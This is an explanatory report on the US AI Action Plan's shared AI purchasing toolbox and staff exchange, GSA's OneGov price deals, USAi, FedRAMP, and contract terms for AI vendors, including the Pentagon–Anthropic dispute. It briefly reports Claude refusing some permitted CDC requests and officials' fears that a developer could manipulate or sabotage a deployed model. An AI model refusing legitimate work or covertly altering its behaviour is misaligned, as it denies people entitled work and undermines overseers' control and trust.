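# The US AI Action Plan's shared AI purchasing toolbox and exchange of AI staff between agencies

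## What the Action Plan asked for in July 2025

"America's AI Action Plan", which the White House published on 23 July 2025, lists what the Trump administration wanted federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence, on subjects from permits for data centres to export controls on chips. One short part covers the government's own use of AI. To bring AI models and specialists to agencies that lack them, it recommends a shared purchasing toolbox, from which any agency could choose among models, and an exchange programme that would lend specialists from one agency to another.

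Three central offices matter for both the purchasing toolbox and the staff exchange. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates and runs shared contracts for the rest of the US government. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, issues memoranda instructing agencies how to buy and use AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's central human resources agency.

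The plan, which President Trump had called for in Executive Order 14179 in January 2025, has no legal force of its own. In the introduction to the White House's plan, formally titled *Winning the Race* (2025), three senior officials wrote that its objective is to "articulate policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver". Giving an agency money or a legal duty to carry out a recommendation requires a second document, such as an OMB memorandum, an executive order or a budget. President Trump signed three executive orders in July 2025, which *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) discusses together with the plan. Those orders dealt with ideological bias in AI models, data-centre permits and AI exports, and none of them created the toolbox or the exchange.

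Both ideas appear in a part headed "Accelerate AI Adoption in Government", which has six recommendations. A separate part lists recommendations for the Department of Defense.

### The purchasing toolbox

The White House described the toolbox in three sentences. GSA would manage it in coordination with OMB, and the result should be "uniformity across the Federal enterprise to the greatest extent practicable" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, as reproduced by AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies). It is unclear whether this means uniform prices, contract terms, security approvals or AI models, which would be very different projects.

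The White House probably did not mean that the models should be uniform, because the next sentence calls for any federal agency to be able to "easily choose among multiple models". A deal with a single supplier would therefore fall short. "Any" probably matters most to small agencies, which have few staff to run their own purchases. The text sets no minimum number of models and no rule for choosing developers, though elsewhere in the plan the White House wanted to exclude those whose systems show "top-down ideological bias". It also doesn't mention open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers. That is a little odd, because the plan's section on open models notes that governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to closed vendors.

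Agencies would have to choose models in compliance with "relevant privacy, data governance, and transparency laws". This could mean that GSA would do the legal checking once for all agencies, or only that it would offer models agencies can use lawfully, with each agency still doing its own checking. The first would save far more work. The list leaves out information security, one of the main checks an AI service has to pass before an agency can use it.

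The Action Plan also said agencies should have "ample flexibility to customize models to their own ends". GSA's April 2024 *Generative AI and Specialized Computing Infrastructure Acquisition Resource Guide* describes customisation ranging from linking an existing model to a searchable database, to retraining a model on different data, to building one from scratch. This flexibility is in tension with uniformity, because the more an agency alters a model, the less GSA's shared tests show about the system in use. The two aims fit together best if prices, contract terms and security paperwork are uniform and the models can vary.

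The last item is a catalogue of other agencies' AI uses, so that a buyer in one department can see whether another has already worked on the same problem. The White House proposed to base it on OMB's existing AI Use Case Inventory. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AGORA's copy of OMB memorandum M-25-21, requires each agency to list its AI uses in that inventory at least once a year and post a public version. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so a catalogue based only on the inventory would leave out the military's uses.

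The plan's description of the toolbox fits a website, a set of contracts or a computing platform about equally well. When GSA later launched USAi, its shared platform for testing and using models from several companies, it said the platform supported the plan. It says the same of OneGov, its programme of negotiating one price and set of terms with a technology maker for the whole government. The passage sets no deadline, budget or measure of success, such as the number of agencies served, the money saved or the weeks cut from a purchase. GSA could therefore meet the recommendation gradually, and it would be hard to show that it had failed.

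### The talent exchange

In one sentence, the Action Plan calls for a staff programme that allows "rapid details of Federal staff" to agencies that need specialised AI talent. A detail is a temporary assignment of a federal employee to other work or another agency, after which the employee returns to the original post. Agencies could arrange details before 2025, so the new elements are speed and a standing programme in place of one-off arrangements.

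The White House gave data scientists and software engineers as examples of staff for the exchange. They can build a system or test whether a vendor's product works on an agency's own data. An agency new to AI may be just as short of contracting officers who understand usage-based pricing, or privacy officials who can judge a data clause. M-25-21 defines "AI and AI-enabling roles" much more broadly, including contracting officials, privacy officials and attorneys. The plan doesn't limit the exchange to its examples, so a programme could include these people too.

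The plan gives OPM only an advisory role ("input") and puts no agency in charge of the exchange, whereas GSA manages the toolbox. It also leaves open how long a detail should last, which agency pays the salary, and whether the lending agency may refuse. The last point seems the most important. A detail moves a specialist without adding one, so the lending agency loses that person's work, and an agency with three good data scientists has little reason to lend one. The exchange makes sense if some agencies have specialists to spare, or if a few months of expert help at the start of a project are worth more than the same months of routine work at the home agency. The plan contains no estimate of either and, as with the toolbox, sets no deadline, budget or target number of details.

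### The recommendations around them

The White House proposed that the Chief AI Officer Council, which brings together the officials in charge of AI at the main agencies, coordinate both measures. The plan would "formalize" the council as the primary venue for cooperation on AI adoption and connect it with six other federal councils. These include the councils for chief information officers, privacy and chief human capital officers (the heads of personnel), which are directly relevant to the toolbox and the exchange.

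Much of this existed already. M-25-21 required OMB to convene and chair an interagency council within 90 days, a deadline that passed three weeks before the plan appeared. The memorandum described the Chief AI Officer Council as the "primary interagency body" for the purpose and set it to end after five years, in April 2030, unless OMB's director extends it. The plan mostly added the links to the other councils.

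The Action Plan also recommended an "Advanced Technology Transfer and Capability Sharing Program", run with GSA, to move AI capabilities and uses quickly between agencies. The toolbox mainly concerns models that agencies choose and adapt, while this programme would let one agency reuse another's working application, which may save more than a discount on the underlying model.

The White House also wanted a mandate that agencies give frontier language models (the most capable general-purpose ones) and training to all employees whose work could benefit. This would create demand for a toolbox because the mandate, taken literally, could cover most office staff in the government, and few agencies could supply that many people through small purchases of their own. However, the plan only recommends the mandate, limits it "to the maximum extent practicable", and doesn't name the office that should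 issue it. The remaining item is a set of pilots, under OMB, to improve services at agencies that deal with large numbers of the public.

### How an agency buys an AI service

Suppose a benefits office wants software that summarises case files. It starts by stating what it needs. GSA's *Buy SI*, the current guidance page for buyers, advises staff to define the problem before looking at products and to try a tool with a small group of users first. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is what GSA now calls AI; GSA still used "AI" on the page in February 2026.) The office also has to work out whether the summaries will be used in decisions about people's benefits, because stricter rules apply if they are.

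It should next check what the agency already owns. As GSA put it in the 2024 guide, "the fastest acquisition may be no new acquisition". A suitable model may come with the agency's office software or be available through a cloud account it already pays for. If nothing fits, the contracting officer can order from the Multiple Award Schedule (GSA's standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts), use one of GSA's other government-wide technology contracts, or run a competition. The same model may be sold by its maker, a reseller, a cloud platform and a consulting firm, often at different prices, and a reseller may add a management fee.

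Once the contract is in place, the service must meet security requirements. The cloud provider must have passed, or be going through, FedRAMP, the government-wide security review of cloud services, including hosted AI models. The agency's own officials must then grant an authority to operate, their formal approval to run the system. GSA advises agencies to build on an approval that another agency has already given. Staff can start using the service only after these steps, and someone has to monitor spending because usage-based charges can grow quickly.

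Duplication can arise at nearly every step. Two agencies that want the same model may each research the market, negotiate terms, test the product and assemble a security file. The Schedule removes some of the negotiating and FedRAMP removes some of the security work, but each agency still has to give its own approval. A well-made toolbox could reduce duplication further by letting agencies reuse prices, clauses and test results. It could not remove all of it, and some is worth keeping, because the same model needs different tests for sorting public comments than for helping to decide who gets a benefit.

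Sources disagree somewhat about what slows agencies down. When OMB issued its new AI memoranda in April 2025, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, put more weight on confusion. It said agencies and vendors struggle with AI guidance added to the general procurement rules, especially over when in a purchase they should assess risks. If FAS is right, a list of well-priced models would leave much of the problem unsolved.

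### What OMB had already required in April 2025

OMB had issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025, almost four months before the plan. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Unlike the plan, both are binding and set deadlines. They replaced two memoranda from the Biden administration. President Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI in January, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not address agency actions under that order. The new memoranda kept much of the earlier structure, including the chief AI officers, their council and the use case inventories.

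Under M-25-21, every agency had 60 days to keep or appoint a chief AI officer, and large agencies had 180 days to publish an AI strategy. Agencies must share custom-built AI code and models across the government unless law, contract or a security risk prevents it, so the plan's sharing programme had a basis in existing rules. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, benefits or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, and give affected people access to human review. They had a year to comply and must then stop any use that falls short, although chief AI officers can grant waivers and small pilots are exempt. OMB also told agencies to train their staff, recruit people with practical experience and keep track of the skills they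 need. It set up no way to lend specialists between agencies, so the plan's exchange was new.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, set the purchasing rules in a memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). They apply to contracts from solicitations issued 180 days or more after the memorandum, and to renewals after that point, so they were not yet in force for new contracts when the plan came out. They do not cover the intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. Contracts must bar a vendor from training its commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. They must also let the agency test the system regularly and, when it runs the evaluation itself, use data that the vendor cannot see.

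Vought worried a good deal about lock-in, where leaving a vendor becomes too expensive. Agencies must ask for terms that make it practical to move data and models elsewhere. Vought also suggested that they favour sellers who avoid bulk pricing, minimum spending and exclusive discounts, because such deals concentrate spending on one company. This is somewhat at odds with a central toolbox, whose obvious advantage is that the government can use its buying volume to bargain. Deals with several competing developers would reduce this conflict, provided that agencies can switch between them.

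M-25-22 gave GSA two tasks similar to what the White House later recommended. Within 100 days, by 12 July 2025, GSA had to develop a plan to release public guides on buying AI, though the memorandum set no deadline for the guides themselves. Within 200 days, by 20 October, it had to develop an online repository where agencies could share what they had learned, possibly including standard contract clauses and the prices they had negotiated for common AI systems. An agency that knows what another paid can bargain better, but the toolbox was also supposed to make the purchase itself easy. OMB restricted the repository to executive-branch agencies, so outsiders cannot see its contents directly.

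## Building the shared purchasing system, August 2025 to November 2026

Over about fifteen months, GSA put together catalogue listings, price deals with AI developers, a shared testing platform and a quicker security review, but it never released a single product called the toolbox.

### Catalogue listings and one-dollar offers

On 5 August 2025, thirteen days after the plan came out, GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule. A listing saves negotiating time but does not guarantee a low price.

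The low prices came from OneGov. On 6 August GSA announced that any federal agency, whatever its size, could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for one year for a total of $1. Anthropic matched the price six days later, and GSA opened that offer to Congress and the courts as well. On 21 August Google offered a package for $0.47 per agency. GSA said it combined the Gemini models with enterprise search, video generation and ready-made agents (programs that work through a task in several steps). Two smaller AI companies also have offers, xAI at $0.42 and Perplexity at $0.25.

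Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's buying arm, told Fox Business in *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform* that OneGov was meant to use "the federal wallet as one negotiating leverage point". Bargaining probably explains only part of these prices. A bulk discount alone wouldn't bring the price down to 47 cents for a whole department, so the developers were almost giving the product away, presumably to win federal users they could charge later. In September 2026, Gruenbaum's successor, Laura Stanton, described the deals as a way for agencies to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase, which makes them sound like free trials.

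### USAi

USAi opened on 14 August 2025, free of charge. It grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA had given its own staff in March. Employees of participating agencies can chat with a model, summarise documents or generate code, and developers can test a model's connection to other software. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi* lists models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as available at launch. xAI's Grok was not included. GSA chooses the models and focuses mainly on American ones.

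Before admitting a model to USAi, GSA checks its safety (for example, whether it produces hate speech), then how well it answers questions, and then how it holds up under red-teaming, where testers try to make it fail. Agency administrators can see the results and compare models on cost, speed, usability and sensitivity to bias. They also get dashboards of how their staff use the platform, which GSA said would help them track performance and "measure maturity". Neither the test results nor the dashboards show whether a benefits office now closes cases faster or makes fewer mistakes, so the agency has to find that out itself. An agency that likes a model can buy it through the usual channels or keep using it on USAi.

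In March 2026 GSA announced a partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that evaluates advanced AI. The center would supply testing tools and methods, and help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows. The two would also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The workflow testing looks like the most useful part, since it could show whether a model helps with government work. GSA's announcement included no dates or specific workflows.

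The platform's name can be confused with that of an unrelated Maryland firm, which Konkel (2026) covered in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*.

### Security approval through FedRAMP 20x

Cloud companies used to need a federal agency to sponsor their application for a FedRAMP security review. This was difficult for newcomers because agencies are reluctant to commit to an unapproved product. FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, does not require a sponsor and automates more of the checking. According to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), FedRAMP gave priority to conversational AI for routine office work and expected to finish the first three authorisations in January 2026. These were at the Low level, which is for data whose exposure would do limited harm.

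More sensitive work needs a Moderate or High authorisation. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), published on 27 October, said Claude for Government had High status. Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's commercial product, was still going through 20x for Moderate, although GSA had included it in the $1 offer fourteen months earlier. GSA lets agencies buy services still under review, so the lack of Moderate status did not block the sale, but it may have limited how agencies could use the product.

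### The change of price in autumn 2026

GSA began charging for USAi at the start of September 2026. Agencies now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. GSA did not answer questions about the size of the fee, and its buying page still listed no amount in late November. An agency can't tell from public information alone whether USAi is cheaper than buying from a developer.

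OpenAI's flat price ended on 30 September. Its new offer is a 50% discount on tokens, the units of text that developers bill for. GSA said there would be no platform fee or minimum order. OpenAI also waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will 2026). Anthropic kept its flat price until 27 October, when it switched to a 40% discount on tokens, also with no minimum order. The discount applies to direct purchases, and Anthropic plans to extend it to purchases through cloud providers.

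GSA listed these prices on its buying page on 25 November 2026:

| Product | Price | Until | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAi | Platform fee plus usage costs | No date given | All federal agencies |
| OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
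| Google Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | All federal agencies |
| xAI Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | All federal agencies |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | All federal agencies |

The remaining flat prices therefore end in early 2027, unless GSA extends them again. The reported end date for Google's offer has moved from 30 September to 15 November and then to February.

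Suppose a year's use would cost an agency $1 million at list price. The agency paid $1 under a flat offer covering the same use. It now pays $500,000 with a 50% discount, or $600,000 with a 40% discount. GSA could record the 50% discount as a saving of $500,000, even though the agency's bill has gone up by $499,999.

The new prices are also harder to predict. GSA promised "stable, discounted pricing" from OpenAI, but a percentage discount still lets the price rise with the list price, and GSA's announcement mentioned no cap on the list price. Use can also grow, especially if staff move from short questions to agents that work through long tasks. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites the analyst firm Gartner, which thinks costs are hard to forecast because vendors are not open about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester,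 another analyst firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. Agencies now bear these risks, which fell largely on the developer under the flat offers. But a small agency with light use will pay little and can stop at any time.

### The $1.4 billion figure

In September 2026 GSA said OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion in total. It attributed $1.4 billion of this to AI agreements, which it said had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is $400 per employee, or about $30 a month since the first AI offer in August 2025. GSA did not explain its method in the announcement, but $30 a month is in the range of an ordinary business AI subscription, so it may have multiplied something like a list price by the number of people with access.

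If GSA did calculate it this way, the figure measures a discount from a baseline, not money returned to the Treasury. An agency that would have bought 5,000 licences at full price, but instead got 50,000 for $1, has saved the cost of 5,000. The other 45,000 may well be useful, but the agency would not have bought them at full price. The figure also doesn't measure whether anyone's work improved.

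The 3.5 million figure is also a little puzzling, because the executive branch has only slightly more than two million civilian employees outside the Postal Service. GSA was probably including military personnel or counting some people once for each tool. Having access to a tool also doesn't mean using it. OpenAI said that more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT under the existing agreements.

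Anthropic estimates that its new discounts will save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40% discount, governments would use $2.5 billion worth of its services at list price and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion. The estimate therefore also implies a large increase in spending, from roughly nothing.

### Do nominal prices create dependence?

Critics worry that agencies that adopt a tool for $1 will find it hard to leave when they have to pay the real price. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Renee Dudley of ProPublica (2026) sees a precedent in Microsoft's offer of $150 million in technical services and a "free" security upgrade after cyberattacks on the government in the early 2020s, and concludes that free offers always have a cost.

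With AI, much of the dependence may come from habit, which FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* calls "behavioral dependency". Staff get used to one assistant, the agency builds it into its workflows, and people who knew how to do the work another way leave. Dropping the assistant then means retraining staff and rebuilding processes, even if the contract lets the agency leave at any time. An agency is in the best position to bargain before this happens, but GSA announced the 2025 offers without giving a price for the period after they ended.

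The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the best test so far. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, with twelve days left on the flat price and no successor announced, HHS gave notice that it planned to buy Claude services without a competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) lists the needs that HHS thought only Claude could meet, including chat, drafting, summarisation and data analysis. Several products on GSA's page can do these things. HHS was in effect arguing that only Claude could continue an existing Claude deployment, which would justify keeping almost any supplier forever. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, read the notice as an apparent admission of dependence.

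That reading seems broadly right, with some caveats. HHS described the award as a limited stopgap before a competition among several suppliers, and it's unclear which existing agreements the award would continue. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, had begun moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in 2026, after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government. So HHS can switch suppliers, at least when ordered to. Switching seems more like a nuisance that officials prefer to put off, but even that gives a supplier some power over price.

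GSA responds that agencies waste more by working separately. In October 2026 Ryan Palmer, who leads the design of GSA's AI systems, described agencies running isolated pilots and "solving the same problems over and over and over again". He said that with USAi, GSA does the "boring" work of buying and testing, and saves agencies months of security approvals and trials. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports his argument but no measurements to support it.

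Palmer's argument is plausible, and a shared platform could also reduce dependence on any one developer, since GSA could change the models while staff kept the same interface. But this only works if staff use USAi for their daily work. For a year, the OneGov offers gave agencies a reason not to, because they could get the developers' own products for almost nothing. Like the products it helps agencies compare, USAi has also gone from free to paid, and GSA has not published its price.

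The new token discounts are an improvement in that they have no minimum spend, which fits OMB's April 2025 advice to agencies against lock-in, and they let agencies choose between competing suppliers. But they do little to stop agencies from staying with a supplier out of habit.

### Who uses it, and who buys separately

There is little public evidence on how many people use USAi. GSA gave no target or forecast at launch, and in its review at the end of 2025 it mentioned "participating agencies" without counting them. FedScoop's account of Palmer's talk has no user numbers. Palmer said that GSA was moving from several small pilots to broader "operational use", which suggests that use had been fairly modest until then.

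Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude, and that use across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. It gave no starting figure, so the growth could be from a small base.

The Pentagon has its own channel, GenAI.mil, although GSA had offered it USAi. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). HHS plans its own standing agreement with several AI suppliers. That agreement could still involve GSA, because departments can set up such agreements under GSA's Schedule contracts. But the departments with the most staff and money seem able to handle much of their AI purchasing themselves. GSA's savings total doesn't show how much of the benefit went to small agencies.

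### How the result compares with the plan

The clearest success is the choice of models. By November 2026 every agency could order from five developers at published discounts. GSA has also made purchasing somewhat more uniform. Prices and ordering routes are now largely the same for all agencies, and GSA wrote its standard AI terms into the OpenAI deal. In the autumn it issued an AI policy for new contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Security approval is less uniform because each agency still decides for itself.

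GSA has left much of the checking on privacy, data governance and transparency to each agency, which is hardest for small ones. It tells buyers to work out what data they can share, how the supplier protects it and where it is stored, and to involve their own privacy officer.

Agencies can customise the AI tools to some extent. Google's offer lets federal workers build their own agents, and agencies can build tools on Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. These are fairly light customisations. GSA's announcements of the OneGov deals do not mention retraining a model on an agency's own data, which some specialised uses might need.

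The catalogue of other agencies' AI uses is the weakest part of the system. OMB's inventory still exists, and HHS listed its uses of Claude there for 2025. But GSA's buying page does not connect products to those entries, so buyers have to search the inventory separately. GSA may have put something more useful in the restricted repository that OMB ordered in April 2025.

USAi is the nearest example of the separate programme to transfer AI capabilities between agencies, because GSA took a chatbot built for its own staff and opened it to the rest of the government. But this is one application from one agency, and neither USAi nor the OneGov deals give other agencies a way to share their own working tools.

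## Using contracts to set conditions for AI developers, July 2025 to late 2026

The government can use its AI purchases to influence how developers build and sell AI, without passing a law. An agency can write conditions into a contract, such as a ban on training the vendor's models on the agency's data. It can test a model before buying it and refuse the purchase if the model does badly. It can also threaten to exclude a company, which does more damage if other customers follow the government's example. A condition may also affect other customers, because a developer that changes its model for the government may prefer to sell everyone the same version. This is less likely when the developer makes a separate government version, as Anthropic does.

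The Trump administration used this influence first to oppose political bias in models, then to seek unrestricted military use of Claude, and finally to set standard terms for AI sold through GSA.

### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. It applies to agencies' purchases of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), gave agencies detailed instructions on 11 December.

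The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. So a model may still write a one-sided speech on request, and a developer could probably keep a debatable instruction if users can read it.

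Few people would object to truth-seeking as a goal, but people disagree about which answers are neutral. Vought set no pass mark for truth-seeking or neutrality and told agencies to collect documents instead. In every request for bids on an LLM, agencies must ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores (often called a model card or system card), user guides, and a way for users to report biased answers. If the planned use warrants it, they can also ask about content filters, bias test results, any training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy another government's rules. Where practicable, agencies should not make vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

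Agencies have to treat these requirements as material to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. They need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", but must do so before extending them. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

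Large developers already publish most of the required documents, so compliance takes little effort and probably changes their models very little. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Resellers are another weak point because, as Vought acknowledged, what an agency can learn through them depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Still, a light approach has some merit, since a strict neutrality test would have had officials decide which political answers are acceptable.

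### The dispute over military use of Claude

The conflict with Anthropic was much more serious. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest public record of it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

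Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". Its restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

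The Pentagon saw this as a supplier trying to control military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said he meant a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic allegedly said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also accused the company of negotiating through the press, and warned that it could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation.

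Both sides had good reasons for their positions on the contract itself. A military doesn't want to have to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation, and a supplier doesn't want to sell a product for work it thinks the product can't do safely. Normally the customer would buy from someone else, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further on 24 February 2026, when he gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

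Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. GSA suspended Claude on USAi the same day and removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA said it was "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". OPM, the Treasury, the State Department and others cut off access within days.

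### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government-wide ban. On 3 April, GSA gave notice that it was restoring Anthropic's products. Lin made her decision final on 27 August.

She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's views on AI, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. By then the government had changed its argument to say that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update.

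GSA and the other civilian agencies had argued that choosing among optional AI models was merely "internal IT housekeeping." Lin rejected this because the agencies had said at the time that they were carrying out Trump's order. This is probably the most important part of the ruling for federal purchasing. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its supplier. An agency can stop buying from a company because it prefers another product, but not to punish the company for what it says.

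The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view of the Pentagon's other legal basis, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court refused to suspend the designation in April, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

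The majority's worry is plausible in general. Developers do train models to refuse some requests, and in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. But in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. And on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which makes it hard to believe that he saw the company as a likely saboteur.

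On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, civilian agencies can buy Claude at GSA's 40% discount while the Pentagon excludes it.

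### GSA's standard AI clause

GSA was meanwhile writing a standard AI clause for its own contracts. It published a draft on 6 March 2026, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026), a week after the ban on Anthropic. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, traces a first version to January, before the dispute came to a head, so the clause may not have begun as a response to it, despite the draft's timing.

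GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) would have required contractors to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the developer's "discretionary policies". These terms were close to what Hegseth had demanded from Anthropic, but they would have applied across the agencies that buy through GSA.

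Although the draft would have barred developers from blocking lawful work with a usage policy or an added filter, it would not have required them to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals learned in training could apparently have stayed. An agency and a contractor could also have agreed to change the licence for a particular order, so a developer with enough bargaining power might have kept its restrictions, but the default would have favoured the government.

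GSA issued a revised draft on 17 June. It covered only LLMs that process government data but set more detailed duties for the contractors it covered, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. On 28 September GSA adopted a further revision as a class deviation, which is an approved departure from procurement regulations for a class of contracts, made without completing a formal rulemaking. The deviation, in memo RGO-2026-01, took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it earlier. They decide whether to add it to existing contracts. It remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a formal rule.

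It is unclear whether the "any lawful" licence survived. Will's news report described the final clause in some detail but mentioned neither the licence nor the ban on refusals based on company policy. GSA may have dropped both, but their absence from a news report is weak evidence. If they survived, a developer selling through GSA could not insist on limits like Anthropic's unless the agency agreed to them.

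Other changes are clearer:

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities, with disclosure of all AI used in the work | AI that the government buys; generally not a contractor's internal tools |
| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to follow both of the order's principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective |
| Ideology | Named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma | No ban on embedding ideological judgments, but the government can test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
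| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing the AI after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, without a cap, if the contractor broke the principles | At most 25% of the affected order |

GSA's retreat on ideology seems sensible, because a neutrality test that names a dogma from only one side of politics isn't very neutral. The government can still run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, so much depends on what agencies decide to measure. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its test questions secret, which would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but also harder to contest a bad result.

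Contractors have seven days to notify the government of a material change that makes a model significantly more biased, less truthful or worse at its work, or that weakens its safety guardrails. This notice is useful because developers often update models during a contract, and an agency's earlier tests may no longer apply. But contractors only have to give notice, and they have to recognise the problem first.

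The data rules let companies that provide hosting, support and maintenance see government data only as far as the contract requires. GSA also defined "government usage context", which covers information that reveals how the government works or what it is doing in private. For example, a sudden run of questions about one company could reveal an investigation. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had criticised HHS's planned Claude purchase, proposed something similar at a GSA listening session in July.

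### What companies objected to

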